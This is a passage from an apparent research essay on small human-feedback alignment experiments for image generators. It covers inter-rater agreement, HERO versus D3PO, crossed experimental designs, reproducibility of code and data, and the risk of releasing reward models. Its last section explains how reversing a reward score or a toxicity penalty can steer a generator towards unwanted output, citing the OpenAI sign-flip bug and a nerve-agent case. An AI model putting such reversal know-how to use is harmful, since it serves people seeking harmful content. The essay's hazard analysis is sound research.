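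The choice of workers also affected the ratings. Otani and colleagues put the same questions to groups that had met different entry requirements. Workers who only had to be adults with a good record of completed tasks rated the generated images 3.81 for realism on average, while workers with the platform's "Master" status rated them 2.65. The Masters also took about twice as long and agreed with one another much more (alpha of 0.53 against 0.11). Readers could easily mistake a gap of more than a point on a five-point scale for the effect of a better generator.

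Later studies give a wide range:

- *CulturalFrames* (2025), which asked whether images met people's cultural expectations, reports alphas from 0.24 to 0.42, depending on the country.
- In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), kappa was 0.57 and 0.58 for two collections of prompts based on photograph captions but 0.33 for a third collection. Raters sometimes disagreed completely when both generators had produced suitable images.
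- The three raters of each image in *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.62 when the review took its evidence from the image itself, and 0.44 when it took it from the text of the scenario.
- *LogiStory* (2026) had 30 people compare eight methods of illustrating stories, with alphas from 0.60 to 0.82. On a subset of four methods, the range rose to 0.84–0.94.

The last result suggests that how much raters agree depends partly on what they are comparing. LogiStory attributes the lowest figure, for aesthetic appeal, to methods whose output looked alike. Raters will therefore agree often when they compare clearly different generators, but the same raters may agree much less on two versions of one method.

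Raters also don't always repeat their own earlier answers. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a rater scored some images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two sets of scores was 0.54, although most changes were to an adjacent point on the scale. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three people gave the same answer on eight of nine repeated items. Nine items are too few to establish much, since the Wilson interval for that 89% runs from 57% to 98%.

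Most of these ratings concern quality, culture or taste, and people probably agree less about those than about whether a seven has a crossbar. Agreement about broken bedrooms and stray text falls somewhere in between. Without a measured rate of agreement between raters, nobody can tell how much of the difference in a new rater's result comes from the rater.

### HERO: three raters, each tied to one seed

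Hiranaka and colleagues used more than one rater in a small-feedback experiment. Their method, HERO, works in rounds. In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a batch of images, and a rater marks each as good or bad and picks the best. A small network learns from these marks, and each image's similarity to the best one becomes its reward for fine-tuning. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good images. Eight rounds of 64 images give 512 labels per task.

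The researchers ran each of four tasks with three seeds and gave each seed to a different rater, who supplied the training feedback and then graded 64 final images from every method. The comparison included the untuned base model, the same model with a longer prompt written by GPT-4, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the generator on a few example images, here the rater's four favourites. The table gives average success rates, with standard deviations in brackets, all in percent.

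| Task | Base model | GPT-4 prompt | DreamBooth | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4 (2.0) | 47.9 (3.0) | 47.9 (8.5) | 80.7 (11.5) |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2 (9.2) | 36.5 (13.4) | 45.3 (14.2) | 75.0 (13.0) |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6 (7.7) | 27.6 (4.1) | 85.4 (9.2) | 91.2 (0.7) |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2 (6.3) | 93.8 (2.2) | 92.2 (5.9) | 99.5 (0.7) |

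HERO has the highest average on every task, and Hiranaka and colleagues report that the advantage held for all three raters. This is useful evidence because each rater applied the same standard to all the methods, so a strict rater would lower every score for that seed but leave the order much the same. But with only three raters, if HERO and one rival were equally good, HERO would win with all three by chance one time in eight.

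For the black cat, sampling only 64 images should produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the observed 13 points must include some other source of variation. The seed and the rater always changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

The GPT-4 prompt involved no training on anyone's labels, yet its results for the black cat had a standard deviation of 13.4 points, when sampling 64 images should produce only 6. Differences between judges are the most likely reason, but three values are weak evidence, and the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the observed one. HERO's standard deviation of 0.7 points on the narcissus task is lower than image sampling alone would normally produce, so it must be partly luck.

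Each rater also judged a generator trained on their own preferences. If a rater disliked pale blue roses, HERO would learn to avoid them and that rater would score the results higher, but another judge might see no improvement. Hiranaka and colleagues saw the effect of personal preference clearly in the mountain task, where one rater preferred green scenery and another preferred snow. Each rater's model learned their preference and also applied it to a new prompt about a hiker on a hilltop.

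Both models scored almost perfectly on the mountain task because they met the stated criterion of showing mountains from a train, but their pictures differed visibly. Similar success rates therefore do not mean that two runs produced similar generators. To find out how much success depends on the rater, each rater would also have to grade images from the others' models.

### A comparison between two papers

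HERO is best known for the claim that it needs less than a quarter of the feedback used by D3PO, an earlier method. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) used D3PO to train a diffusion model to draw normal hands from the prompt "1 hand", as reported in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. People labelled 1,000 images in each of five rounds, and after about 5,000 labels, 33.3% of the hands were normal. With 1,152 labels, HERO averaged 34.2% over eight seeds, with 128 images per seed.

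Hiranaka and colleagues used the same prompt and number of sampling steps, but they copied D3PO's figure from the earlier paper instead of running the method, so different people decided which hands were normal. The 0.9-point difference is well within image sampling error, which is about 3 points either way for HERO's figure alone. A modest difference in how strictly people judged the hands could have an even larger effect, in favour of either method.

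The comparison therefore supports the weaker claim that HERO, with about 1,150 labels, clearly improved on its own starting point, which Hiranaka and colleagues put at 11.9% normal hands. It remains uncertain whether D3PO would have needed four times as many labels to satisfy the same raters. Both groups could easily grade the same few hundred images from the untuned model, which would reveal any difference in their standards.

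Yang and colleagues used different procedures for different tasks. For goals that a program could score, such as file size, they ran five seeds. They mention no such repeats in their main account of the hand task, where each run needed thousands of human labels. For image safety, they relied on one annotator and one checker because they considered it something people differ little about, but they reported no measurement of this. Their test of how well images match prompts was better designed because 16 people supplied the training feedback and 5 others judged the results, so no judge graded a model trained on their own choices.

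Cost is the obvious reason so few runs are repeated. *Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) still describes learning from human feedback as highly inefficient for diffusion models. But cost is a weaker reason when a full set of labels takes three minutes.

### What researchers report

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mostly from 2017 to 2022. Only 20 included any human evaluation. Of those 20:

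- 18 gave the number of images or other samples assessed;
- 11 gave the number of raters;
- 4 gave the number of ratings per sample;
- 3 gave the raters' pay;
- none reported how well the raters agreed.

Many studies used fewer than 100 samples per model. To test whether that was enough, Otani and colleagues collected ratings for 1,000 prompts and four generators, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of prompts. With few prompts, the generators' ranking could change by chance. Their paper gives two thresholds for a stable ranking, more than 100 prompts in one place and more than 500 in another. The number needed depends on how close the generators' ratings are. They also collected 60 ratings per image for a small set of images. When they drew only a few of those ratings, Stable Diffusion's pictures sometimes appeared to match their captions better than real photographs did.

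Otani and colleagues propose a protocol in which workers rate each image individually for realism and for its match with the text, rather than ranking it against other generators' images, because such rankings lose their meaning once those generators are out of date. Every point on the scale has a specific label. Three people rate each image, and researchers report the raters' qualifications, pay and agreement on a standard form. Otani and colleagues published their rating interface and the individual ratings as well as the averages.

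In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced an overall rating of how well an image matched its prompt with yes-or-no questions about single facts. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" becomes one question about the motorcycle and another about its colour, so a "no" refers to only one fact. In *TextCanvasBench* (2026), raters scored nine outputs side by side without knowing which generator had made each. The paper reports three ratings per image, the raters' agreement, and intervals that account for the choice of prompts.

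Reporting practice remains uneven. *Alchemist* (Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 test prompts, took the majority vote of three experts and applied a significance test to the result. That test accounts for variation from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of experts. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) showed each pair of images to only one person, so it estimated agreement from the ratings of each generator as a whole. This cannot show how often two people would disagree about the same pair. These two examples show that better reporting is possible, but not how common it has become.

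### A design that separates the sources

Small-feedback experiments have an advantage here, because the sources of variation that repeated seeds miss are cheap to draw again. A larger project could hardly ask three people to produce 100,000 labels each. For the watermark task of Yoon and colleagues, a suitable experiment might run as follows:

1. The base model generates three separate batches of 300 churches, each with about 34 malign images.
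2. Three raters independently label all three batches, which gives nine sets of labels. At one image a second, each rater needs 15 minutes.
3. The team trains two reward models, or two ensembles, on each set of labels, using the same two training seeds throughout. This makes 18 in all.
4. Each of the 18 guides the generator from the same 300 sampling seeds, producing 5,400 images.
5. Three new people judge all the images in random order, mixed with 300 from the unguided model and 300 repeats. They do not know which model made an image, and they work from the same written criteria. Each needs about 100 minutes.

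This is a crossed design, meaning that every rater labels every batch and every judge sees every image. Comparing two reward models with the same rater and batch but different training seeds isolates V_init. Changing only the batch isolates V_images, and changing only the rater isolates V_rater. Differences between judges' verdicts on the same image measure their disagreement, and the repeats measure each judge's consistency. An ordinary repeat of the experiment would change several of these factors at once.

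The right analysis depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on such designs, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things being compared, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect them all. Strictness that a judge applies equally to every image doesn't affect the claim that guidance beats filtering, but it does affect the claim that fewer than 1% of images are malign.

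Estimates of separate variances can also be misleading in small samples. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which separates language models' preferences from the effects of the measuring method, checks for this by running the same analysis on artificial data in which the method has no effect. Any effect still found in that data indicates how much to expect from noise alone. A team could do the same here by simulating 18 identical reward models.

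This check would matter because malign images are so rare. At a rate of 0.76%, 300 images generated with each reward model would include only about two malign ones, too few to reveal small differences between models. The team can get more information without extra labelling by comparing how all 18 reward models score the same labelled test images, including borderline cases. Three raters and three batches also give only a rough idea of how much raters and batches vary in general, and adding more of either would help more than generating more images.

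If a full crossing is too expensive, the team can rotate the work. *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (2024) divided nine raters into three groups and the prompts into three blocks. Each group judged images for a presentation, a phone background and a T-shirt, with a different block of prompts for each purpose. Every prompt therefore appeared with every purpose, but no rater judged it more than once. An alignment team could rotate judges across reward models in the same way and have everyone judge a shared set of a few hundred images to measure disagreement. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) instead had the same six people use every rating method, which prevents differences between people from distorting the comparison.

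Other teams can repeat this analysis only if the released labels list each rater's verdict separately, along with the rater's code, the batch and the seeds.

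## What published code restores and what it leaves out

Published code shows much of how an experiment ran. But an experiment that uses a small amount of human feedback also depends on people's judgements of particular images, which the code does not contain. How thoroughly another team can check the result depends on what else is public.

### From the paper alone to a full release

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of release: the paper alone, with code, with data, or with both. Human-feedback experiments need finer categories because their data come in several parts. Each row of this table includes everything in the rows above it.

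| Public material | What another team can now check | What it still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Whether the claim holds with new code, labels and raters | Why its own result differs, if it does |
| Code | Settings missing from the paper; whether the program matches the description | Whether the original labels produce the reported result |
| Labels | How many images raters marked, and how often they agreed | What the raters saw, unless the program can regenerate the images exactly |
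| Labelled images | Whether retraining gives a similar reward model; whether new raters agree | Whether the retrained model matches the one behind the result |
| Reward-model weights | How the original reward model scores new images and guides the generator | Whether the original judges applied their criteria consistently |
| Evaluation images and their labels | The reported percentage, by recounting or with new judges | Whether the claim holds for new labels and raters, which takes a replication |

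The paper alone is often enough for a replication. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes trying to reproduce 255 papers by writing new programs without consulting the authors' code, and succeeding with 162. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) adds that the success rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. A matching result from a new program is good evidence because the new program is unlikely to repeat the old one's bugs. A different result is hard to interpret, since the cause could be the new code, labels or raters, or a false claim.

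Published code for the experiment by Yoon and colleagues would show which of the paper's two accounts of data augmentation is correct. But a team that trained on its own labels and ended with 2% of churches malign, instead of 0.76%, still could not tell whether the code or the labels caused the difference.

Labels are of limited use without the images they describe, because even a published seed may not reproduce them on another computer. Publishing the labelled images avoids this problem.

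With the original reward model's weights, a team can test training and sampling separately. Suppose a retrained reward model leaves 3% of church images malign, while the original leaves 0.8% in the same sampler. Then the sampler works, and the difference arose in training. If both leave 3%, the more likely cause is the sampler or how the images were judged.

Evaluation images are useful even without the other parts, because people can use them to check the main result without running anything. At one image a second, a new judge could review the 2,500 images behind the church result in about 42 minutes. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a similar check for conference papers, in which authors submit their model's output with the evaluation script and a reviewer reruns the script. Five reviewers who tried this needed about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one.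 The proposal covers only measures that a program can compute, but a human judge could replace the script. Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that authors could forge the output files. A team with the code, weights and seeds could guard against this by regenerating a few images.

### Why code cannot replay live feedback

In some experiments, such as HERO, people label images while training is under way. Code alone cannot reproduce such a run.

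Suppose a second team uses the original seed and gets the same first batch, but its rater picks a different best image. That choice changes HERO's rewards, which changes the update to the generator. From the second round on, the second rater therefore sees different images, and the original rater's remaining labels don't apply to them.

Publishing the rater's choices would solve this only if the program regenerated every batch exactly. A record that image 17 was the best of round 3 is misleading if the second team's image 17 shows something else. Small numerical differences can also grow, because each round trains on the previous round's output.

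A full record would contain the images and labels from every round and a copy of the generator's weights after each update. Another team could then check each round separately, for example by loading the generator from round 3, updating it with that round's images and labels, and comparing the result with the generator from round 4. The images for a run of 512 labels would take up at most a few hundred megabytes. Hiranaka and colleagues state in their repository that the program saves the images it generates during training to a local folder, so they probably had much of this record when each run ended.

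The same problem affects D3PO's five rounds of labelling and, to a lesser extent, the tench task of Yoon and colleagues, where only the reward model changes between rounds.

### Three repositories compared

The repositories for HERO, D3PO and ImageReward differ widely in what they offer.

| | HERO | D3PO | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Training program and configuration files | Training program | Training, scoring, fine-tuning and test programs |
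| Library versions | Not listed in the README | Fixed for 6 of 10 libraries | Fixed for fine-tuning; listed with the driver version for one test |
| Labels and images | None mentioned; new images stay on the user's computer | No packaged releases; the repository is too small for the images | Training data, test rankings and test images |
| Reward model | No weights mentioned | The method has none | Weights that load with one line of code |
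| Licence | None mentioned in the README | MIT | Apache 2.0 |

HERO's README gives the command that starts training, but its installation instructions still have a placeholder where the repository's address should be. A second team could use the code to replicate the experiment with its own raters, but not to repeat the original training or recount the reported success rates.

The D3PO repository of Yang and colleagues was 14.5 MB when an index last recorded its size in 2024. That is less than 3 KB for each of the roughly 5,000 labelled hand images, far too little for usable pictures. However, a small repository doesn't necessarily mean the data is unavailable. ImageReward's is only 4.18 MB because Xu and colleagues keep the data and weights elsewhere and link to them.

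ImageReward also makes it easy to check whether an installation works. The README lists the scores that four example pictures should get, and scripts download the test data and reproduce two of the paper's tables. For one of those tables, Xu and colleagues warn that results from other software environments typically differ by up to 0.1.

ImageReward had the advantage that its raters judged existing pictures, so its dataset was complete before training began. But file size is not a good reason for HERO to leave out its labels and images, which would make a much smaller download than ImageReward's 137,000 comparisons.

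### How often papers share code that works

Estimates of how many papers come with code depend on what researchers count. *Paper2Code* (2025) found GitHub links in the abstracts of 19.5% of papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched the full papers and had a language model inspect the repositories. Their counts show training or test code for 49% of papers at the same three conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) relied on what the papers reported and put the figure for 2024 at 69%. Part of the gap between 49% and 69% probably comes from papers that only promise code and from repositories that don't contain any, though the 2026 study also covered a slightly different set of conferences and left out theoretical papers.

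Empty and missing repositories are common. Hicsonmez and colleagues found 14,885 apparent code links in papers from five conferences in 2025. Their program failed to download 4,407 of them and downloaded another 2,046 in which a language model found no training or test code. Some of these links led to other people's tools, so not all of them show a failure to release promised code.

At the four conferences held in both 2024 and 2025, Hicsonmez and colleagues counted training or test code for about 48% of papers each year, although they describe a marked decline in code sharing in 2025. The share with training code fell from 45% to 40%. That matters for alignment experiments because test code alone does not show how researchers trained a reward model from the labels.

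Available code may still fail to run or to give the reported result. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The table shows the best agent for each type of release.

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
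| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Across all four agents, 22% of attempts succeeded with code and 10% without. Code may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups contain different papers and authors who release everything may also run simpler or more careful experiments. It is unclear whether releasing the weights as well made a difference, since the gap between 41% and 27% could easily be due to chance.

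Even with everything available, the best agent failed on 20 of 34 papers. Some agents measured the wrong file. For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description gave a different setting from the paper. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the reported number. No person repeated these attempts, so it is unclear how many failures were due to the agent and how many to seeds or hardware.

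Agents do much better when somebody has already confirmed that the code runs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 39 tasks based on papers whose code had been checked in this way. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four solved 97.4%. These agents were also stronger than those in *RECLAIM*, so prior checking does not explain the whole difference. In a separate trial with 20 papers, people working with an agent took less than half as long as people working alone. An alignment team could get some of this benefit by installing its own release on a clean computer before publishing it.

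Gundersen and colleagues had people try to reproduce 22 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2016, spending up to 40 hours on each. They fully or partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data, compared with 5 of the 15 that shared only data. With so few papers, a standard exact test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.06. Coakley and colleagues nevertheless applied these two rates to 11 years of conference papers and estimated that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64% between 2014 and 2024. The estimated rise reflects more sharing of code and data, as they did not rerun any of the papers.

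Gundersen and colleagues also found a link between failed reproductions and poorly documented data, but not poorly documented code. Reproduction failed for all five studies whose online dataset differed from the one in the paper. The finding about code is weaker, because only studies that shared code could have badly documented code, and nearly all of those were reproduced successfully. In an alignment experiment the labels and labelled images are the data, so a team with limited time should probably document them first.

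### Rerunning a concept-removal method

In *Unmasking the Veil*, Garg and Tiwari (2024) reran Kumari and colleagues' method for removing an artist's style, a particular object or a memorised picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method fine-tunes the generator to treat a specific prompt like a more general one, so a request for a Van Gogh painting, for example, should produce an ordinary painting.

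This case was favourable because the original code was public and the training signal came from prompts and the generator's own images, so there were no human labels to recover. Garg and Tiwari still had to make new choices. They used ChatGPT to write 200 training prompts and 10 evaluation prompts for each concept, and they computed the main measure for memorised pictures differently from the original paper. They said they were looking for the same trends, not the same numbers. The rerun was therefore partly a reproduction and partly a replication.

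The main trends held. The generator became less likely to produce the target, and the better of the original paper's two training methods again outperformed the other. Garg and Tiwari also found that the generator still produced some brand logos and, when given a vague prompt about cryptocurrency, a bitcoin image that the method should have removed.

The researchers also found a problem with the CLIP score, which rates how well a whole image matches a whole prompt and so fell only slightly when a logo disappeared completely. They noticed this only because they looked at the pictures. Rerunning the original evaluation would have given the same misleading score. Releasing the evaluation images from an alignment experiment would let others do the same kind of check.

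### When a base model disappears

Code that works today may stop working when the files and software it depends on change. In *RECLAIM*, one agent failed to install the software for eight fully released papers. Five of these failures happened because a package had no ready-made version for the test machines' processors. Alignment experiments also depend on a base model that another organisation usually hosts.

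At the end of August 2024, the company Runway removed a version of Stable Diffusion from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Stanford researchers had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models and code that had not been actively maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) identifies the model as version 1.5, which people had downloaded more than 6 million times in the previous month. Its writers had asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model and believed their questions led to the removal. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down itself.

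Version 1.5 is HERO's base model, and many other experiments used it. Any program that requested it from Runway's address now stopped with an error. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the user aki0327 took this for a licence problem and asked for access. Another user explained that the repository no longer existed and recommended a copy with the same content. Other people had uploaded copies too. In *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, flishh describes one as a mirror, and in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, ZXC172 calls another an archival re-upload. Users have had the same error at Stability AI's address for Stable Diffusion 2.

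Someone who knows about other copies of the base model can repair the code by changing the download address. Switching to a different base model is a bigger change, because the original labels may not suit it. A second team also needs to check that a copy is genuine. The original team can help by publishing a checksum, a short string computed from a file that changes if the file does, so that others can verify a copy from any source.

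The removal did little to restrict access to the model. IEEE Spectrum found version 1.5 still available on another site, Civitai, together with hundreds of models derived from it.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

Researchers who rerun other people's experiments can present their findings through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, Joelle Pineau started it as a small community project in 2018, and it is now an official track at NeurIPS 2026. The journal TMLR must first accept a paper, and a committee then checks that it fits the track. The organisers welcome studies that confirm a result, careful studies that fail to reproduce one, and studies that use AI to do the work.

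The 2026 track covers claims published from 2025 onwards, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. HERO qualifies because it appeared at a 2025 conference, but D3PO and the experiment by Yoon and colleagues are too old.

The call strongly recommends sharing code and tells authors to archive it with Software Heritage, which gives source code a permanent identifier that a paper can cite. The archived copy remains available if the original repository is deleted or altered. The advice covers only source code, so an alignment team also needs a separate long-term archive for its labels, images and weights, and a checksum for its base model.

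### AI agents that rebuild experiments from the paper

AI agents can now write much of the missing code. In PaperBench, a common test, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), the agent had 24 hours and one GPU for each paper, and a full evaluation cost about $832. *Paper2Code*, an earlier system, writes a repository from a paper. Its errors were mostly in syntax and imports, and automatic repair usually fixed them in a few attempts.

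In more recent tests, agents completed large parts of an experiment more often than the whole. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) gave ten agent set-ups 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. Each agent received the paper, a description of the task and the scientific software it needed. Graders reran each submission from scratch and scored only the results it produced. The best agent, using GPT-6-Astra, averaged 59% but passed the 90% threshold for full reproduction on only 13 tasks. No agent passed on 71 of the tasks. For *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) published twelve workspaces that an agent had produced, so that others can inspect how it rebuilt each study.

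In the largest trial, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine papers from the ICML conference over 19 days in the summer of 2026. The agents could use any released code, but Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers' guide, notes that many papers come without any. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that at least one claim was verified for 51% of the 2,226 papers examined, and that 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong.

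In *RECLAIM*, the most common error in rebuilding a method was to write it without checking any part against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 attempts. Agents that succeeded usually ran the original program. When they had to rebuild something, they first compared it with a reported value. The rates in *RECLAIM* probably understate what agents can now do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money.

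None of these tests focuses on human-feedback experiments. An agent could probably rebuild Yoon and colleagues' method without much difficulty, because the method consists of a standard image classifier, a few equations and a public generator. But the agent could not recover the original rater's decisions from the paper. If it labelled the images itself, it would be testing whether the method works with an AI rater.

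As agents improve, published code matters less for saving other people programming time. It remains the best record of what the original team ran, including details that the paper omits or gets wrong. Small reference files become more useful. For example, a few labelled images with expected scores would let an agent or a person check early whether a rebuilt reward model behaves like the original.

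Withholding code offers less protection than the low rates of full reproduction suggest. *RECLAIM* counts an attempt as successful only if it comes close to a particular published number, but someone who wants to misuse a method needs only a version that works well enough, and they can judge that by looking at the pictures. Failed attempts are also cheap to repeat, since each attempt in *RECLAIM* cost about $12. A partly working program may still be useless, and some methods are much harder to rebuild than a small classifier with guidance. But if a method is simple and the paper describes it fully, withholding the code would probably delay a capable person by hours or days. It would also deprive a team trying to verify the result of the only exact account of how the original team obtained it.

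## How alignment code and reward models could serve harmful ends

A reward model trained to tell wanted images from unwanted ones is just as useful to someone who wants the unwanted ones. The danger of a release depends on how much more such a person could do with it than with the generator alone.

### A score has two ends

The binary reward model in the worked case gives each image a probability r of being benign. The probability of it being malign is therefore 1 − r, or 90% for an image that scores 0.1. A pairwise reward model can also be reversed, because its ranking from best to worst can be read from worst to best. Filtering, guidance and fine-tuning can follow the score in either direction, so in principle each could make a feature more common or less common.

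The score may be less accurate at picking out bad images than good ones. Yoon and colleagues weighted their training so that the reward models err towards rejecting images. With the looser threshold, the bedroom models kept 74.5% of the images, of which 4.16% were broken. Since 12.6% of all the images were broken, about 37% of the discarded ones must have been. Someone searching the discarded images for broken bedrooms would find mostly good ones.

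### Two reversals on record

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were using human ratings to train a language model to continue texts in a positive tone. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model's output stayed close to natural language. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a run.

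Nobody in this case wanted explicit text or changed the raters' instructions. The low ratings meant to prevent such text were enough to train the model to produce it.

The other case involved Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company that was invited to speak about the misuse of AI at an arms-control conference. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's software normally penalised molecules that it predicted to be toxic. For the talk, its researchers deliberately made the software reward predicted toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent. The researchers synthesised none of them and published the result as a warning. They recommended that developers offer such models through an online interface and share code and data on request,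 which is a form of gated access.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software. Nobody tested the new molecules, so the experiment did not show that they were toxic.

The comparison with image generators is imperfect. Somebody would still have to synthesise a toxic molecule, whereas a harmful image is complete once it is generated. On the other hand, users of the toxicity predictor could not have judged a molecule's toxicity themselves by looking at a diagram of it. Most people can see at once whether a picture shows a watermark or a naked body, so a reward model for such features mainly saves them from checking each image themselves.

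### The defence that the method adds no new capability

Yoon and colleagues similarly argue that their method is no riskier than other research on content filtering, because it gives the base model no new abilities.

The target distribution multiplies the base model's probability for each image by a score between 0 and 1. An image that the base model has no chance of producing therefore still has no chance of appearing after alignment, and reversing the score would not change that.

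If the base model already produces unwanted images, a person who wants one can keep generating until one appears. If a share q of the output is unwanted, this takes 1/q attempts on average. A 95% chance of getting at least one takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) attempts, or about 3/q when q is small. The table applies these formulas to the starting shares in the five tasks.

| Unwanted feature | Share q | Average attempts for one | Attempts for a 95% chance |
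|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar on a seven | 11.9% | 8.4 | 24 |
| Watermark on a church | 11.4% | 8.8 | 25 |
| Face in a tench picture | 68.6% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Broken bedroom | 12.6% | 7.9 | 23 |
| Stray text | 23.7% | 4.2 | 12 |

A person looking at one image a second would almost certainly find any of these features within half a minute.

A released reward model would shorten the search only slightly. In the bedroom example, the filter discards about three-quarters of the broken images. Someone looking for a broken image among the discards would view 2.7 pictures on average instead of 7.9, which saves about five seconds. The generator would have to make slightly more images than before, because the filter lets some broken bedrooms through.

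Withholding the labels would do little to prevent misuse. The watermark labels took about three minutes to collect, so anyone could make a similar set about as quickly. Withholding the code would delay misuse for longer, but AI agents can now rebuild much of a simple method from the paper.

### Where the defence weakens

The argument depends on the unwanted images being fairly common. If a generator produces something once in a million images, a person checking one image a second would need, on average, more than 11 days without a break to find it. For an output that appears once in 10,000 images, the average wait is 2.8 hours. A method that multiplied the odds by ten would save about two and a half hours on that search, compared with seven seconds for the watermarked churches. It is uncertain how well small-feedback methods would work on such rare outputs, because the reward model also needs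 examples to learn from.

The defence also assumes that somebody is willing to sort through the images. A person who wants one picture can put up with seven failures, but someone running a paid service needs almost every attempt to succeed. Raising the success rate from 12% to 98% could therefore turn an unreliable generator into a usable product, even though it adds no capability in the sense that Yoon and colleagues use.

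Labels may also be much harder to obtain than they were for watermarks. Collecting 30 examples of a feature that appears once in 10,000 images would mean looking through about 300,000 images, which takes 83 hours at one a second. A published set would save others that effort, unless they could find suitable examples elsewhere, as Yoon and colleagues did with the Shutterstock screenshots. Some labels require scarce expertise. Others are illegal to gather, such as labels for CSAM, which ordinary research teams cannot collect because possessing it is a crime in most countries. If an authorised body trained a reward model on CSAM, outsiders could not easily replace the model, and the three-minute argument would not apply.

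A released reward model can also be used with a different generator. Yoon and colleagues compare their method with the base model, but other people may have fine-tuned that model to produce material the original rarely or never made. The relevant baseline is therefore the generators available to whoever downloads the reward model.

Fine-tuned weights are the easiest release to misuse, because they need no separate reward model or guidance program. Releasing a generator trained to avoid harmful output may do little damage. But if a team tuned a generator towards harmful output, perhaps to test a safeguard, anyone who obtained the weights could use them without understanding how they were made.

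### Three kinds of hazard

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, offer a way to sort these cases. They distinguish three hazards by the type of person each would help:

- A product hazard is software that people can use directly for harm. It helps those with little technical ability, and those whose motive is too weak to justify much effort.
- A data hazard is detailed information or output, such as code, training data or a model, that others could turn to harmful use. It helps people who have some technical skill but no access to good researchers.
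- An attention hazard directs people towards a harmful idea. It helps those who had not realised that a technology could serve their aims.

Precautions against one hazard can make another worse. Researchers can limit an attention hazard by saying little about misuse in public, but public concern may persuade companies to build defences against harmful products.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe three stages by which research can lead to harm. The first is awareness, when people with harmful aims learn of a capability and believe it will help them. The second is deployment, which depends on their skills, how easily they can reproduce and modify the research, and how well it fits into what they already do. The third is sustained use, which follows only if the results seem worthwhile. Once a capability has become easy to use and has proved profitable, it is much harder to restrict, an effect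 Ovadya and Whittlestone call the access ratchet.

Their paper does not discuss alignment experiments, but the parts of a release fit the scheme roughly as follows.

| Part | Main hazard | Who could use it | Position on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Data | People who can program and have a generator | Makes deployment easier |
| Labels alone | Very little | Almost nobody, without the images | Barely past awareness |
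| Labels with images | Data, and direct harm if the images are themselves harmful | People who can train a classifier | Shortens the work before deployment |
| Reward model | Data | People who can connect it to a generator | Close to deployment for people with that skill |
| Generator tuned towards harm | Product | Anyone who can run it | Ready for use, and for sustained use if the results satisfy people |

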